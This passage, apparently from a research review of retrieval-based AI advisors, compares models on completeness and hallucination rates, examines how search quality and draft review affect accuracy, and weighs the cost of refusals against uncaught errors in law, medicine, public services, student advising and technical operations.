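The model comparison is evidence against a fixed trade-off between completeness and hallucination. GPT-5.4 had the highest completeness, at 70.3%, and the full system using it had a hallucination rate of 8.7%. Some larger open-weight models came close to its completeness but hallucinated in 23.8% to 30.6% of claims. Switching from one of them to GPT-5.4 would greatly reduce hallucination without reducing completeness.

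Among the best models, there may still be a trade-off between avoiding hallucination and being complete. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 5.6%, but stated only 62.3% of the vital facts. A developer who chose it over GPT-5.4 would get three fewer hallucinated claims in every hundred but lose eight percentage points of completeness. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. The experiment also did not vary the grounding rule, so it does not show what happens when a developer makes a given model stricter.

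Sainju and colleagues conclude that completeness depends mainly on search and faithfulness mainly on the model. Their results fit the claim about completeness, but search clearly affects faithfulness too. In Das and colleagues' GDPR test, switching GPT-5 from keyword to embedding search raised its rate of hallucinated claims from 1.5% to 5.6%, and in TRACE, better search reduced hallucination for every model.

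The facility's own tests also support this. When the researchers replaced the model that ranks search results with an older method on 19 of the questions, completeness fell from 64.5% to 31.8% and hallucination rose from 7.7% to 30.0%. The older method often failed to produce a usable ranking, so this test shows the effect of broken search more than the value of slightly better search. In another test on the same questions, the researchers removed the step in which a second model reviews each draft. Hallucination rose to 11.4%, which could be chance, but completeness barely changed, which suggests that a final check need not make answers less complete.

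The advisor failed in two ways on questions that needed several records. When staff records of a topic were thorough but spread out, it tended to leave things out. Asked to summarise two months of work on one kind of simulation, it identified the three main strands but stated only 25% of the vital facts, and 8% of its claims were hallucinated. When the evidence lay in scattered, terse log entries and the search found only some of it, the advisor tended to hallucinate the rest. Questions of this second kind were common among the medium-difficulty questions, which had a hallucination rate of 21.6%, compared with 10.1% for the hard questions.

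### What each field can afford

An advisor's mistakes matter less if someone catches them, and its refusals matter less if the user can find the answer another way. Both conditions vary across the legal, medical, public-service and technical fields.

| Field | Who can check the answer | Likely cost of a refusal | Likely cost of an error nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A lawyer, who has a professional duty to do so | Time spent on an ordinary search | A bad argument, or a penalty from the court |
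| Medicine | A clinician, or nobody if a patient asks directly | A short delay for a clinician; a longer one for a patient | Physical harm |
| Public services | The user, often without specialist knowledge | A phone call, a wasted trip or a missed payment | A wrong decision about tax, benefits or where to get help |
| Student advising | The student or an adviser | A delay, possibly past a deadline | Wasted money or a missed place |
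| Technical operations | Staff who know the equipment and can open the records | A longer search, perhaps while equipment is down | A wrong repair and more downtime |

An advisor can be less cautious when users check its answers. If an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the advisor should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be correct. If the user catches three-quarters of errors before acting on them, and checking takes little time or effort, the average error does only as much harm as a correct answer does good, and the threshold falls to 50%.

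Lawyers don't always check AI output, even though they have a duty to. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which lawyers' AI-assisted court documents contained invented citations or faulty legal analysis. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers who verify every statement lose much of the promised efficiency, while those who don't may neglect their professional duties. An answer with fewer claims and precise citations may therefore serve a lawyer better than a longer one with a slightly lower error rate per claim.

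It is harder to compare how often users need several sources, because neither Vals AI's test nor *TRACE* gives the share of real questions that can be answered only by combining several sources. About 7% of the questions in Vals AI's test involved more than one jurisdiction, but a question about a single jurisdiction can also require several cases. In *TRACE*, 9% of queries combined a location with another condition, but the researchers chose that proportion.

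Advice on benefits and tax is probably among the hardest cases. Eligibility often depends on several rules and on facts that users may not know to mention. Many users can't judge whether an answer leaves out a rule, and a refusal may leave them without money they are owed. Searching again or asking about a missing fact would help them more than a stricter or looser grounding requirement.
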